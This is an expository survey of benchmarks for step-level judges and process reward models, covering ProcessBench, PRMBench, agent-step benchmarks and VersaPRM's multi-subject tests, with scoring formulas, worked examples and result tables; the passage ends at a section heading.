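# Benchmarks for step-level judges outside mathematics

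## What a step-level judge does and what a benchmark can ask of it

Large language models work through hard problems in steps. To answer an algebra question, a model writes a chain of short deductions that ends with an answer. To do an errand, such as booking a flight, a model with access to tools (a search engine, a calendar, a command line) takes an action, reads the result and takes another. A model that uses tools this way is called an agent. A step-level judge is a model that assesses the steps one by one. Developers use such judges to pick the best of several attempts, to abandon a bad attempt early and, during training, to reward the good parts of an attempt.

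Most early work on step-level judges concerned mathematics, where a final answer is easy to check. The judges' training labels came from mathematics, and so did the benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled cases that researchers use to compare judges. A newer group of benchmarks tests whether such judges can also spot a bad inference in a legal argument or a wrong click on a web page.

In a written solution, a step is roughly a paragraph. Models break their paragraphs erratically, though. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, had a language model redraw the breaks so that each paragraph held one complete piece of reasoning. For an agent, a step is one message or action. The full record of an agent's run is its trajectory, which papers write more or less as

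(u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T)

where u is the instruction, each a is an action and each o is an observation, meaning whatever the environment returned. Papers differ on how much of this the judge sees. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which deals with agents that analyse data, folds the agent's reasoning, its action and the resulting observation into one unit, so the judge scores an action after seeing what it did. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, give the judge only the history up to the action. Rating an action before its result comes back is presumably the harder job.

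### Judging the answer and judging the way to it

An outcome judgment covers only the result of an attempt, while a process judgment covers each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two as ways of training a model on grade-school word problems. One model learned almost entirely from whether its final answers were right, and another learned by imitating complete human solutions. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5 and 22.3 per cent respectively. But when human raters read solutions with correct final answers, they found at least one bad step in 19.8 per cent of the first model's solutions and 11.4 per cent of the second's. The raters disagreed considerably, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

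It is much more certain that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in 3.5 per cent of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8 per cent of the solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete attempt, while a process reward model, or PRM, scores each step for correctness. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one of each at OpenAI and had both choose among many sampled solutions to competition problems. The PRM chose better, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. A more tightly controlled comparison with smaller models gave the same result. They also tested both models on questions from recent science exams. On 60 chemistry questions, the PRM's choice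 was right 80.0 per cent of the time, the outcome model's 68.9 per cent, and a simple majority vote among the sampled answers 71.7 per cent. This result is encouraging for judges outside mathematics, but the test was small, and Lightman and colleagues wrote that they did not know how far their findings would carry beyond mathematics.

A PRM is a language model with extra training. It reads the problem and the solution, and at the end of each step it outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Training pushes the number towards 1 on steps labelled good and towards 0 on steps labelled bad. To compare whole solutions, people either multiply each solution's step scores or take the lowest. A solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.405 by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

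A prompted judge needs no such training. It is a general language model instructed to go through the steps and find errors or rate each one. Zheng and colleagues, who call it a critic model, asked for the number of the paragraph that contains the earliest mistake. A prompted judge can reason at length before answering, which a plain scoring PRM cannot, but this makes it more expensive to run. The boundary between prompted judges and PRMs is not sharp, since *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys a growing number of PRMs that write a critique first and derive the score from it.

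### Where step labels come from

A PRM needs a great many labelled steps. In mathematics these have come mainly from two sources, and the sources measure different things.

One is human marking. For PRM800K, the dataset behind their PRM, Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A neutral step was correct and reasonable but did not advance the solution. The labellers mostly saw solutions that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by the best PRM at the time. In nearly all of the dataset, they stopped at the first negative step. Stopping there makes sense because the correctness of later steps is debatable. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds x = 2 where x should be 3, and then makes no further algebra mistakes. Each later line follows from the one before, but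 all of them depend on the wrong value of x.

The other source is the rollout, which dispenses with human labellers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took a solution, cut it off after a given step, and had a model finish it several times over. If N is the number of continuations, the step's label is

soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

or, in a cruder version, a hard label of 1 if any continuation gets there and 0 if none does. With eight continuations of which three succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The method is cheap enough that the team labelled some 440,000 solutions with it.

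A rollout measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. A wrong step can get a good label if the continuation fixes the error or reaches the right answer by luck, and a correct step can get a bad label if the problem is too hard for the model completing the solution.

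### One run, five questions

In an invented example, a user tells an agent to book a half-hour meeting with Dana and Luis on Thursday afternoon, in a room with a screen, and to invite them both.

| Step | What the agent does | What the environment returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens both calendars for Thursday | Dana is free from 14:00 to 17:00, Luis from 15:00 to 17:00 |
| 2 | Searches old invitations for a room the two have used before | No results |
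| 3 | Notes that both are free at 14:00 and looks for a room with a screen at that hour | Room 4 is free |
| 4 | Reserves Room 4 for 14:00 | Reservation confirmed |
| 5 | Sends both invitations for 14:00 | Invitations delivered |
| 6 | Reports to the user that the meeting is on | Nothing |

Step 2 is exploratory, a sensible attempt that yielded nothing. At step 3 the agent misreads Luis's calendar. Step 4 is correct in itself, since the room was free and has a screen, but it depends on the mistake in step 3.

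A benchmark can test whether the judge finds the first error, which here is at step 3. The judge has to name that step, or state that there is no error if it finds none. ProcessBench tests judges of mathematics this way, which avoids any argument about steps 4 to 6.

*Is each step good?* A benchmark that asks this can't avoid the argument over how to label steps that follow a mistake, so it needs a rule to settle it. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels: +1 for a step that is correct and advances the task, 0 for one that is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 for one that is wrong or harmful. Under its error-propagation rule, every step that depends on an earlier mistake also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The labels for the booking run would then be +1, 0, −1, −1, −1, −1. Without the rule, a labeller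 could reasonably give step 4 a +1.

A benchmark can require the judge to name the kind of error, such as an agent misreading what a tool returned. Alternatively, its designers can sort the errors by kind and see which ones judges miss. *PRMBench* (2025) sorts its errors this way, with 83,456 step labels on 6,216 samples. Like ProcessBench, it covers only mathematics, so the two serve as a baseline for comparing benchmarks in other fields.

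A benchmark can test whether a judge picks the better of two actions, as the cases in ToolPRMBench do. In our example, a benchmark could stop the run after step 2 and have the judge choose between looking for a room at 14:00 and looking for one at 15:00. The judge only has to compare the two actions, not decide whether either is good in itself.

An outcome judge decides whether the run succeeded. Here it did not, because Luis cannot come. AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web agents, has judges answer this question about whole runs, along with others such as whether the agent caused side effects. It has no step labels, so it tests outcome judgment, though the same models often serve as step-level judges. The outcome can also change while the steps stay the same. If Luis's earlier appointment is cancelled on Wednesday, the booking works out, but step 3 is still a misreading. *Plug-and-Play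 Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) separates process reward from outcome reward because runs with the same outcome can differ in whether the evidence supports their steps.

### Good at one question, bad at another

Suppose one judge labels the booking run +1, 0, +1, −1, −1, −1. It gets five of the six labels right but misplaces the first error. Another judge answers +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1, which locates the first error correctly but gets only two labels right. Label accuracy and first-error accuracy can diverge more easily in long runs, because one early mistake can affect a dozen later labels.

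Real judges can also rank differently depending on whether they are scored on every step or only on the first error. On the part of AgentProcessBench that comes from BFCL, a collection of tool-calling tasks, Fan and colleagues found that Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview labelled 77.6 per cent of steps correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat 71.6 per cent. On the first error, Gemini was right in 40.8 per cent of runs and GPT-5.2-Chat in 58.0 per cent. The choice between the two models for these tasks therefore depends on which score is used. Reversals like this are the exception, since the two scores had a correlation of 0.90 across the 20 models in the study.

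Zhang and colleagues trained one mathematics PRM on 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions and another on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. When picking the best of eight solutions, the rollout-trained judge was right 65.9 per cent of the time and the human-trained judge 64.9 per cent. That one-point lead deserves little weight, particularly as a plain majority vote beat both with 66.2 per cent. The difference was much larger on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error. The human-trained judge scored 56.5 and the rollout-trained judge 40.1, on a measure that balances flawed and flawless solutions. A benchmark that only checks whether a judge picks right answers could therefore miss a large difference in how well judges find errors in the steps.

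### Why an agent's step is not like a line of proof

An agent's actions alter files, documents and running services during the run, whereas a line of proof changes nothing outside the page. *ClawGym II* (2026) describes a general set-up in which the evaluator determines the outcome from the final state of those files, documents and services. Some of the changes are permanent. After step 5 of the booking run, two people have a wrong invitation and the agent can only send a correction, whereas a solver who finds a slip in line 3 can cross out everything below it. Fan and colleagues give mistaken emails and deleted files as examples of damage that backtracking cannot repair.

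Other mistakes do almost no harm. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a web page and returns with the back button. It also describes an agent that has to post a comment on a page but must first leave the page to log in. Leaving looks like a step away from the goal, but the task is impossible without it. A label of −1 doesn't distinguish a stray click from a deleted file, and a judge that rewards only visible progress would mark down the login.

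Whether a step is correct also depends on what the environment returned. The claim in step 3, "Both are free at 14:00", would be true if Luis's calendar had been different, so a judge can only catch the error by checking the observation at step 1. For most lines of a proof, a judge needs only the problem statement and the rules of mathematics.

Xi and colleagues conclude that agents' actions have no clear-cut correctness, and that a judge should estimate how likely the run is to succeed after an action and how much the action changed that likelihood. This applies the idea behind rollouts to agents, and it has the same problem. If the booking agent is restarted eight times after step 3, and in three of those runs it rereads the calendars and switches to 15:00, step 3 gets a hard label of 1, though any person would call it a mistake. Fan and colleagues instead had people judge the steps themselves.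 Their labellers agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps, which suggests that correctness is clearer here than Xi and colleagues claim, although the use of a neutral label partly supports their view.

Neither approach handles omissions easily. According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), failures in agent tasks may come from missing actions, thin evidence or aimless exploration, with no clearly invalid step. If the agent had booked the right room at 15:00 and then stopped without inviting anyone, every step would have been good but the task would have failed. A judge looking for the first error would have to answer "none" or label the agent's stopping as the error.

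## ProcessBench and PRMBench: error detection in mathematics

ProcessBench and PRMBench contain only mathematics, but they provide a baseline for judges in other fields. A judge's score in chemistry, law or web browsing is hard to interpret without a mathematics score for the same kind of judge to compare it with.

ProcessBench and PRMBench differ mainly in where their errors come from. ProcessBench collects mistakes that language models made without being asked to, while PRMBench was built by having a language model add errors to correct solutions.

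### What ProcessBench asks

Zheng and colleagues took problems from the test sets of four public collections. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH has competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, 400 for GSM8K and 1,000 for each of the others, half with a right final answer and half with a wrong one. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first error, and Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed.

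The judge reads the problem and the solution, whose steps are numbered from 0. It outputs the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. A step counts as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misunderstood concept, or if it omits a condition or justification that the solution needs to be valid. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on proof checking, introduces a benchmark with a stricter standard, under which a missing justification can count as an error even if the solution is valid without it.

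One of the test problems asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 of the solution recalls that the cosine repeats every 360 degrees, and step 1 reduces 568 to 208. Both are right. Step 2 claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, and so turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). Step 3 rewrites that as cos 28°. The correct output is 2. (The right n is 152.)

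Step 3 applies a valid rule to an expression that came from an earlier error. Whether such a step counts as wrong is debatable, so the benchmark tests only whether a judge can find the first error. A PRM does not name a step, so the researchers treat the first step it classes as wrong as its answer. For some PRMs, this is the first step whose score falls below a chosen cut-off.

### First-error F1 and what guessing earns

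Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the judge names exactly the right step, and b the share of flawless solutions for which it answers −1. The score is their harmonic mean:

first-error F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

This F1 score differs from the usual one, which combines precision and recall. Researchers compute this score for each of the four collections and average the results.

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it is low when a judge does badly on either flawed or flawless solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted as a judge on GSM8K, passed every flawless solution (b = 100 per cent) but found the error in only 15.5 per cent of the flawed ones. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 57.8, but the F1 is 2 × 15.5 × 100 / 115.5 = 26.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite weakness on Omni-MATH, where it located 32.0 per cent of the errors but accepted only 0.8 per cent of the flawless solutions,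 for an F1 of 1.6.

A solution with n steps has n + 1 possible answers, so a judge that guesses uniformly is right with probability 1/(n + 1) on flawed and flawless solutions alike. Its score is the harmonic mean of those two accuracies, which is also 1/(n + 1). Flawed Omni-MATH solutions have 8.6 steps on average, so the chance score is about 1/9.6, or 10 per cent. GSM8K solutions are shorter, and the chance score there is about 16 per cent. A judge that always answers "no error" scores 0 because it never finds a mistake, and a judge that always names a step also scores 0.

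A cleverer guesser can do better without reading a word. It can answer "no error" more often, and it can exploit the fact that first errors cluster in the early steps. Suppose it answers "no error" with probability p and otherwise names a fixed position that is right for a share q of the flawed solutions. Then a = (1 − p)q and b = p. The F1 is highest when p = √q / (1 + √q), and at that point it equals

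2q / (1 + √q)²

If the fixed position were right for a fifth of the flawed solutions, for instance, the guesser would score about 19. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend reporting a judge's gain over the best of three blind rules: always naming the first step, the middle step or the last step. The correction matters a lot for the agent runs they study, where always naming the last step is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time.

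A ProcessBench score in the teens may therefore reflect no skill. A judge with some skill can also score near zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located more than twice as many Omni-MATH errors as choosing steps at random would, but it scored near zero because it reported errors in nearly every error-free solution.

### The first results

The scores below date from December 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The bottom row gives the estimated score for uniform guessing, based on average solution lengths.

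| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (PRM) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (PRM) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (prompted) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
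| o1-mini (prompted) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Uniform guessing | 16 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 13 |

Every judge did worse on harder problems, but some PRMs' scores fell especially sharply. Skywork-PRM-7B went from 70.8 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, only about 10 points above uniform guessing. The cut-off explains little of this drop. Zheng and colleagues had set it on GSM8K, but choosing the best cut-off for Omni-MATH raised the score only to 23.1.

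ProcessBench suggests that the training labels may be at fault. Math-Shepherd's rollout labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, and may not suit solutions by other models. They also treat right answers as evidence of right steps, which works badly on hard problems. Among solutions with right answers, the experts found mistakes in 18.8 per cent for MATH, 32.2 per cent for OlympiadBench and, as already mentioned, 51.8 per cent for Omni-MATH. At the Omni-MATH rate, a rollout that reaches the right answer is more likely than not to contain an error. The rate rose with difficulty for every model that generated solutions.

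The human-labelled PRM in the table supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K starts from the same family of models as Skywork-PRM-7B and scores slightly lower on GSM8K, but more than twice as high on Omni-MATH. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also supports it, reporting that a PRM trained on rollout labels averaged 27.7, with 35.2 on GSM8K and 18.9 on Omni-MATH.

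The prompted judges did better partly because they could reason before answering. However, their scores are not directly comparable, because the open models, including QwQ, answered each question eight times and were scored on the majority answer, while GPT-4o and o1-mini answered once. When QwQ answered once, without random sampling, its average dropped from 71.5 to 49.1, well below GPT-4o's. Much of its apparent lead over GPT-4o therefore came from extra computation.

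### ProcessBench in 2026

The best published scores have changed less than one might expect. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, compared a new PRM with sixteen other judges, and o1-mini still had the highest score, 87.9. Their GPRM-14B scored 75.8, the highest of the PRMs listed. The comparison includes no frontier model from 2026, so the best current score is probably higher.

Unlike an ordinary PRM, GPRM receives the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones before it judges a step. This helps with solutions that backtrack, where an exploratory step can look like an error until later steps use it. The judge put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6 per cent of cases without the later steps and 15.7 per cent with them.

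Special training may not be necessary. *LeanPRM* reports 79.5 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with no training as a judge, and training it as a verifier changed that score by at most 0.4 points. The set-ups differ, so this does not prove that Qwen3 beats GPRM, but it does show how much general reasoning models have improved since QwQ. Training a model to solve problems did not automatically make it a better judge, though. *LeanPRM* also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve problems, which raised its accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0 to 47.5 per cent, but the model then scored below its untrained version on every outside benchmark of judging.

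Cheap labels have also become more useful. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a PRM on final answers alone, assuming that a solution is right only if all its steps are. The resulting judge averaged 64.3, compared with 56.5 for the 2024 PRM trained on human labels. The assumption is false for many olympiad solutions, as the 51.8 per cent figure shows, so the researchers tested the effect of such errors by deliberately labelling some flawed solutions as correct. With 20 per cent of this noise, the average fell only to 62.0.

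*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines human step labels with final-answer labels. Its PRM estimates how likely each step is to break a sound argument or repair a broken one, so a label on the final answer also provides training signal for the earlier steps. The PRM scored 56.2 when trained only on final-answer labels and 58.3 when trained only on a fifth of PRM800K's human step labels. Trained on both, it scored 65.8, so human step labels evidently still add information that answer labels don't provide.

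The easier parts of ProcessBench are becoming saturated. *OPV* (2025) separates detecting that a solution has an error from locating it, and most of the long-reasoning models it tested scored above 90 per cent on detection, the easier task. One reason is that ProcessBench's solutions come from models that did not reason at length, and their mistakes tend to be elementary. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes two of the benchmark's difficulty tiers as effectively saturated. It also warns that the harder problems have been public for years, so a judge may rely on a memorized solution instead of checking the steps. It uses a newer benchmark, Hard2Verify, which contains recent olympiad-style problems with solutions by frontier models.

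### How PRMBench makes its errors

PRMBench's designers took completely correct solutions from PRM800K and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one so that it contained a specified kind of flaw. The 6,216 items have 13.4 steps on average, of which 2.1 are wrong, and the judge has to label every step. (An appendix applies the method to physics, chemistry and biology.)

The items fall into three groups. *Simplicity* covers steps that waste effort without making the answer wrong. *Soundness* covers false or contradictory statements. *Sensitivity* covers details that are easy to overlook, such as a missing condition. It also tests whether the judge accepts unfamiliar but correct solutions. The invented examples below all use a right-angled triangle with legs of 6 and 8 and longest side c = 10.

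| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | The solution works out the area, 24, and never uses it |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | It derives c = 10 from c² = 100, then goes back and derives c² = 100 from c = 10 |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | It states that the longest side equals the sum of the legs |
| Soundness | Step consistency | The legs are 6 and 8 in one step, 6 and 9 in another |
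| Soundness | Domain consistency | It applies a formula that holds only for equilateral triangles |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | It declares that 36 + 64 is "without any doubt" 110 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | The problem no longer mentions a right angle, but the solution uses Pythagoras' theorem anyway |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | It splits √(36 + 64) into √36 + √64, which looks like a legitimate rule |
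| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | No flaw: it recognises a 3-4-5 triangle at double size |

Eight of the categories have 750 to 758 items each. Multi-solution consistency has 165, all correct solutions that QwQ wrote, so a judge that approves everything makes no errors in that category.

The simplicity group penalises PRMs for approving redundant steps, but a redundant step is still correct, so a PRM trained to recognise correct steps is likely to approve it. PRM800K has a neutral label, but Zheng's team counted neutral steps as good when they trained their PRM on it. A low simplicity score may therefore reflect the definition of a good step used in training rather than a weakness in mathematics.

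### PRMScore and its baseline

PRMBench uses F1 in the usual sense. For wrong steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong, recall is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean. A second F1 treats the correct steps in the same way. The overall score combines the two:

PRMScore = w₁ · F1(wrong steps) + w₂ · F1(correct steps)

*PRMBench* says only that the weights on its two F1 scores were chosen to spread the models apart, but the published numbers fit weights of one half each. For example, GPT-4o had an F1 of 46.7 on wrong steps and 86.9 on correct ones, which gives 66.8. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that uses the same measure, states that the weights are one half each.

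The paper lists random guessing at 50.0. Only about 16 per cent of the steps are wrong, and a guesser that labels 16 per cent of steps as wrong at random gets an F1 of 16 on the wrong steps and 84 on the correct ones, which average 50. Labelling each step by coin toss would score about 43, and labelling every step as correct about 46. Because 50 is about the most that blind guessing can achieve, it is a sensible baseline for a judge. It is much higher than the chance level on ProcessBench, so raw scores from the two benchmarks should not be compared.

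### Results on PRMBench

The top score in the original tests was 68.8, shared by Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini, though o1-mini judged only 394 of the items. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0, which is worse than random guessing. People scored 83.8, but this figure comes from only three volunteers and 450 items, with each volunteer covering three of the nine categories. It shows that the task is feasible, but it is not a precise human baseline.

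The PRMs scored lowest on simplicity, averaging 51.7 against 60.0 on soundness. Even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged only 5.4 per cent of the wrong steps in the non-redundancy items, as one would expect of a judge that learned to look for correctness. The multi-solution items, which contain no errors, raise the PRMs' sensitivity average to 69.7. The PRMs averaged 54.4 on missing prerequisites and 59.5 on deceptive statements.

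Many PRMs accept wrong steps too readily. ReasonEval-7B labelled 95.5 per cent of correct steps correctly but only 21.2 per cent of wrong ones, while GPT-4o's figures were 82.9 and 58.2. How readily a PRM accepts steps can depend heavily on the set-up. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 65.1 in the paper's main comparison but 36.2 in its analysis of bias, where it accepted only 30.1 per cent of correct steps. A change of cut-off would explain the gap, though the paper does not discuss it. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the lower figure as a baseline, which made Skywork-PRM-7B look far weaker than it may be.

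The top scores have since risen. GPRM-14B reached 74.6, with 67.2 on simplicity.

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also inserts errors into mathematics solutions, but sorts them by the kind of reasoning that goes wrong, such as breaking a problem into parts or verifying a result. The benchmark has 2,995 flawed solutions with 20 types of error, and the best PRM scored 68.0.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

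Researchers who insert errors can get about 750 examples of circular reasoning without waiting for models to produce them, and they know what kind of flaw each item contains. But inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

One published item shows the problem. The task is to compute a product of four cosine expressions, and the solution correctly reduces it to a product of squared sines. GPT-4o altered the solution so that it then uses the formula for a *sum* of sines, which doesn't help. Steps 8 to 15 are labelled wrong. Math-Shepherd failed here, scoring the first seven steps 77 to 88 out of 100 and the next seven only slightly lower, at 64 to 79. But the wording also reveals that the error was planted, because the last step reads "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x", which no ordinary solver would write. Step 9 only states the sum formula,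 which is true, so it is wrong only if irrelevance counts as an error.

Judges do not rank the same way on the two benchmarks.

| Judge | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| R-PRM-7B | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| GPRM-14B | 75.8 | 74.6 |
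| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 |

o1-mini leads GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench's natural errors but by only 2 on PRMBench's inserted ones. GPRM-14B trails o1-mini by 12 points on ProcessBench but beats it by almost 6 on PRMBench. A likely reason is that the first stage of GPRM-14B's training used solutions into which researchers had inserted errors of specified types, much as in PRMBench. GPT-4o may have an advantage on PRMBench too, since it wrote most of the errors. The two benchmarks also differ in scoring and in what they count as an error, so the origin of the errors cannot explain every reversal.

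PRMBench also overlaps with the training data of many PRMs, because it draws on both the training and the test part of PRM800K. A PRM trained on that dataset may have been trained on the original, correct version of a solution and could flag the altered step because it is unfamiliar. R-PRM, which She and colleagues trained on analyses of PRM800K steps, scored 66.8 on PRMBench, but how much the overlap helped is unknown. Overlap does not guarantee a high score, since Llemma-PRM800K-7B, also trained on PRM800K, scored only 52.0.

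ProcessBench has a milder version of the same problem. For their own PRM, Zheng and colleagues removed every PRM800K problem that also appears in the benchmark. This prevents direct copying, but the solutions are still similar in style. *LeanPRM* reports that a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K kept an 8.1-point lead on ProcessBench, and links this partly to short solutions resembling those in the verifier's training data. The same verifier did badly at picking out correct proofs, accepting about 79 per cent of all proofs when only 30 per cent were correct.

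Neither benchmark measures how well a judge picks answers. The PRMBench paper also tested seven PRMs on choosing the best of eight solutions to MATH and OlympiadBench problems. Their average accuracies ranged only from 72.7 to 75.1 per cent, while their PRMScores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5. Math-Shepherd, the weakest of the seven at labelling steps, picked solutions slightly better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest. The rank correlation between PRMScore and accuracy, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was −0.05. With thirteen PRMs and four sets of problems, it was 0.28. A judge can misread many steps and still choose well, as long as it tends to give right solutions the higher total.

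## The VersaPRM test: picking answers in fourteen subjects

Step labels in subjects such as law and biology were scarce in early 2025, but exam questions in those subjects come with answer keys. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used the answer keys to test judges outside mathematics indirectly. It had a language model answer each exam question many times, used a judge's scores to choose among the answers, and measured how much this improved accuracy. Picking answers this way is a poor check on how well a judge evaluates individual steps.

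The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. It covers mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering, computer science, biology, health, psychology, business, economics, law, history, philosophy and a mixed category called "other". Zeng and colleagues drew 150 questions from each category and removed 41 duplicates, which left law with 145 and philosophy with 149. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, then wrote 128 solutions to each question. The resulting test set, MMLU-Pro-CoT-Eval ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), has no step labels.

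### From step scores to a vote

Without a judge, the usual way to choose is majority voting, which takes the answer that most solutions give. In weighted majority voting, each solution's vote counts for as much as the judge's score for that solution. A PRM scores steps, so the scores first have to become one number. For a solution with step scores p₁, p₂, …, p_k, Zeng and colleagues compared three aggregation rules:

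- min: the lowest of p₁, …, p_k
- last: p_k
- average: (p₁ + … + p_k) / k

The weighted vote adds up these numbers for all solutions that give the same answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.

Suppose a model answers a law question five times, and the right answer is D. The scores here are invented.

| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Min | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
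| 1 | B | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 2 | B | 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 3 | B | 0.7, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 4 | D | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 5 | D | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

A plain vote picks B by three to two. Under the min rule, B's total is 0.9 and D's is 1.5, so D wins despite having fewer votes. B wins under the other two rules, by 2.1 to 1.5 with the last score and by 1.8 to 1.57 with the average. The judge gave the second step of every B solution a low score, but the last score ignores that step and the average combines it with the scores of the other steps. Min also worked best for VersaPRM on the real questions, and all the gains below use it.

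The gain from a weighted vote depends on the solutions as well as the judge. If 12 of 16 solutions give the same wrong answer and 4 give the right one, the judge has to score the right ones more than three times as high on average for the right answer to win. If no solution contains the right answer, even a perfect judge can't select it.

### Why zero is the chance level

Zeng and colleagues report each judge's gain in percentage points, calculated as the accuracy of the weighted vote minus that of the plain vote. A judge that gives every solution the same score doesn't change the result, so its gain is exactly zero. If the scores are random, each answer's total is roughly proportional to its number of votes, so the majority usually still wins. The noise flips only some of the close votes, and the gain should be around zero or slightly below. A gain near zero is this test's equivalent of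 the chance level on ProcessBench.

These are the gains with 16 solutions per question. VersaPRM, in the last column, is a PRM that Zeng and colleagues trained on all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Plain vote (% right) | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 | +7.46 |
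| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.27 | +0.33 | +2.80 |
| Business | 61.34 | +0.87 | +1.68 | +3.16 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | −0.13 | +0.67 | +2.93 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 | +1.47 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 | +4.30 |

Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM appears to be the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. Both it and Math-Shepherd help most in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and do little in law, history and philosophy. The gains seem to depend on how much calculation a subject involves. Computer science, which Zeng and colleagues class as close to mathematics, gained less from the Qwen judge than business did, perhaps because many business questions are calculations of interest or prices. The plain vote was wrong on almost two thirds of the law questions, so a lack of room for improvement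 can't explain the result there.

Zeng and colleagues also tried best-of-N selection, which takes the answer of the single highest-scoring solution instead of voting. One solution is usually less reliable than a majority, so picking at random would lose to the plain vote, and a judge with some skill can still lose to it. With best-of-N, the open math-trained PRMs failed to beat the plain vote anywhere outside mathematics, even in the group of subjects that contains physics and chemistry. VersaPRM beat it in every group.

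### Telling a gain from zero with 150 questions

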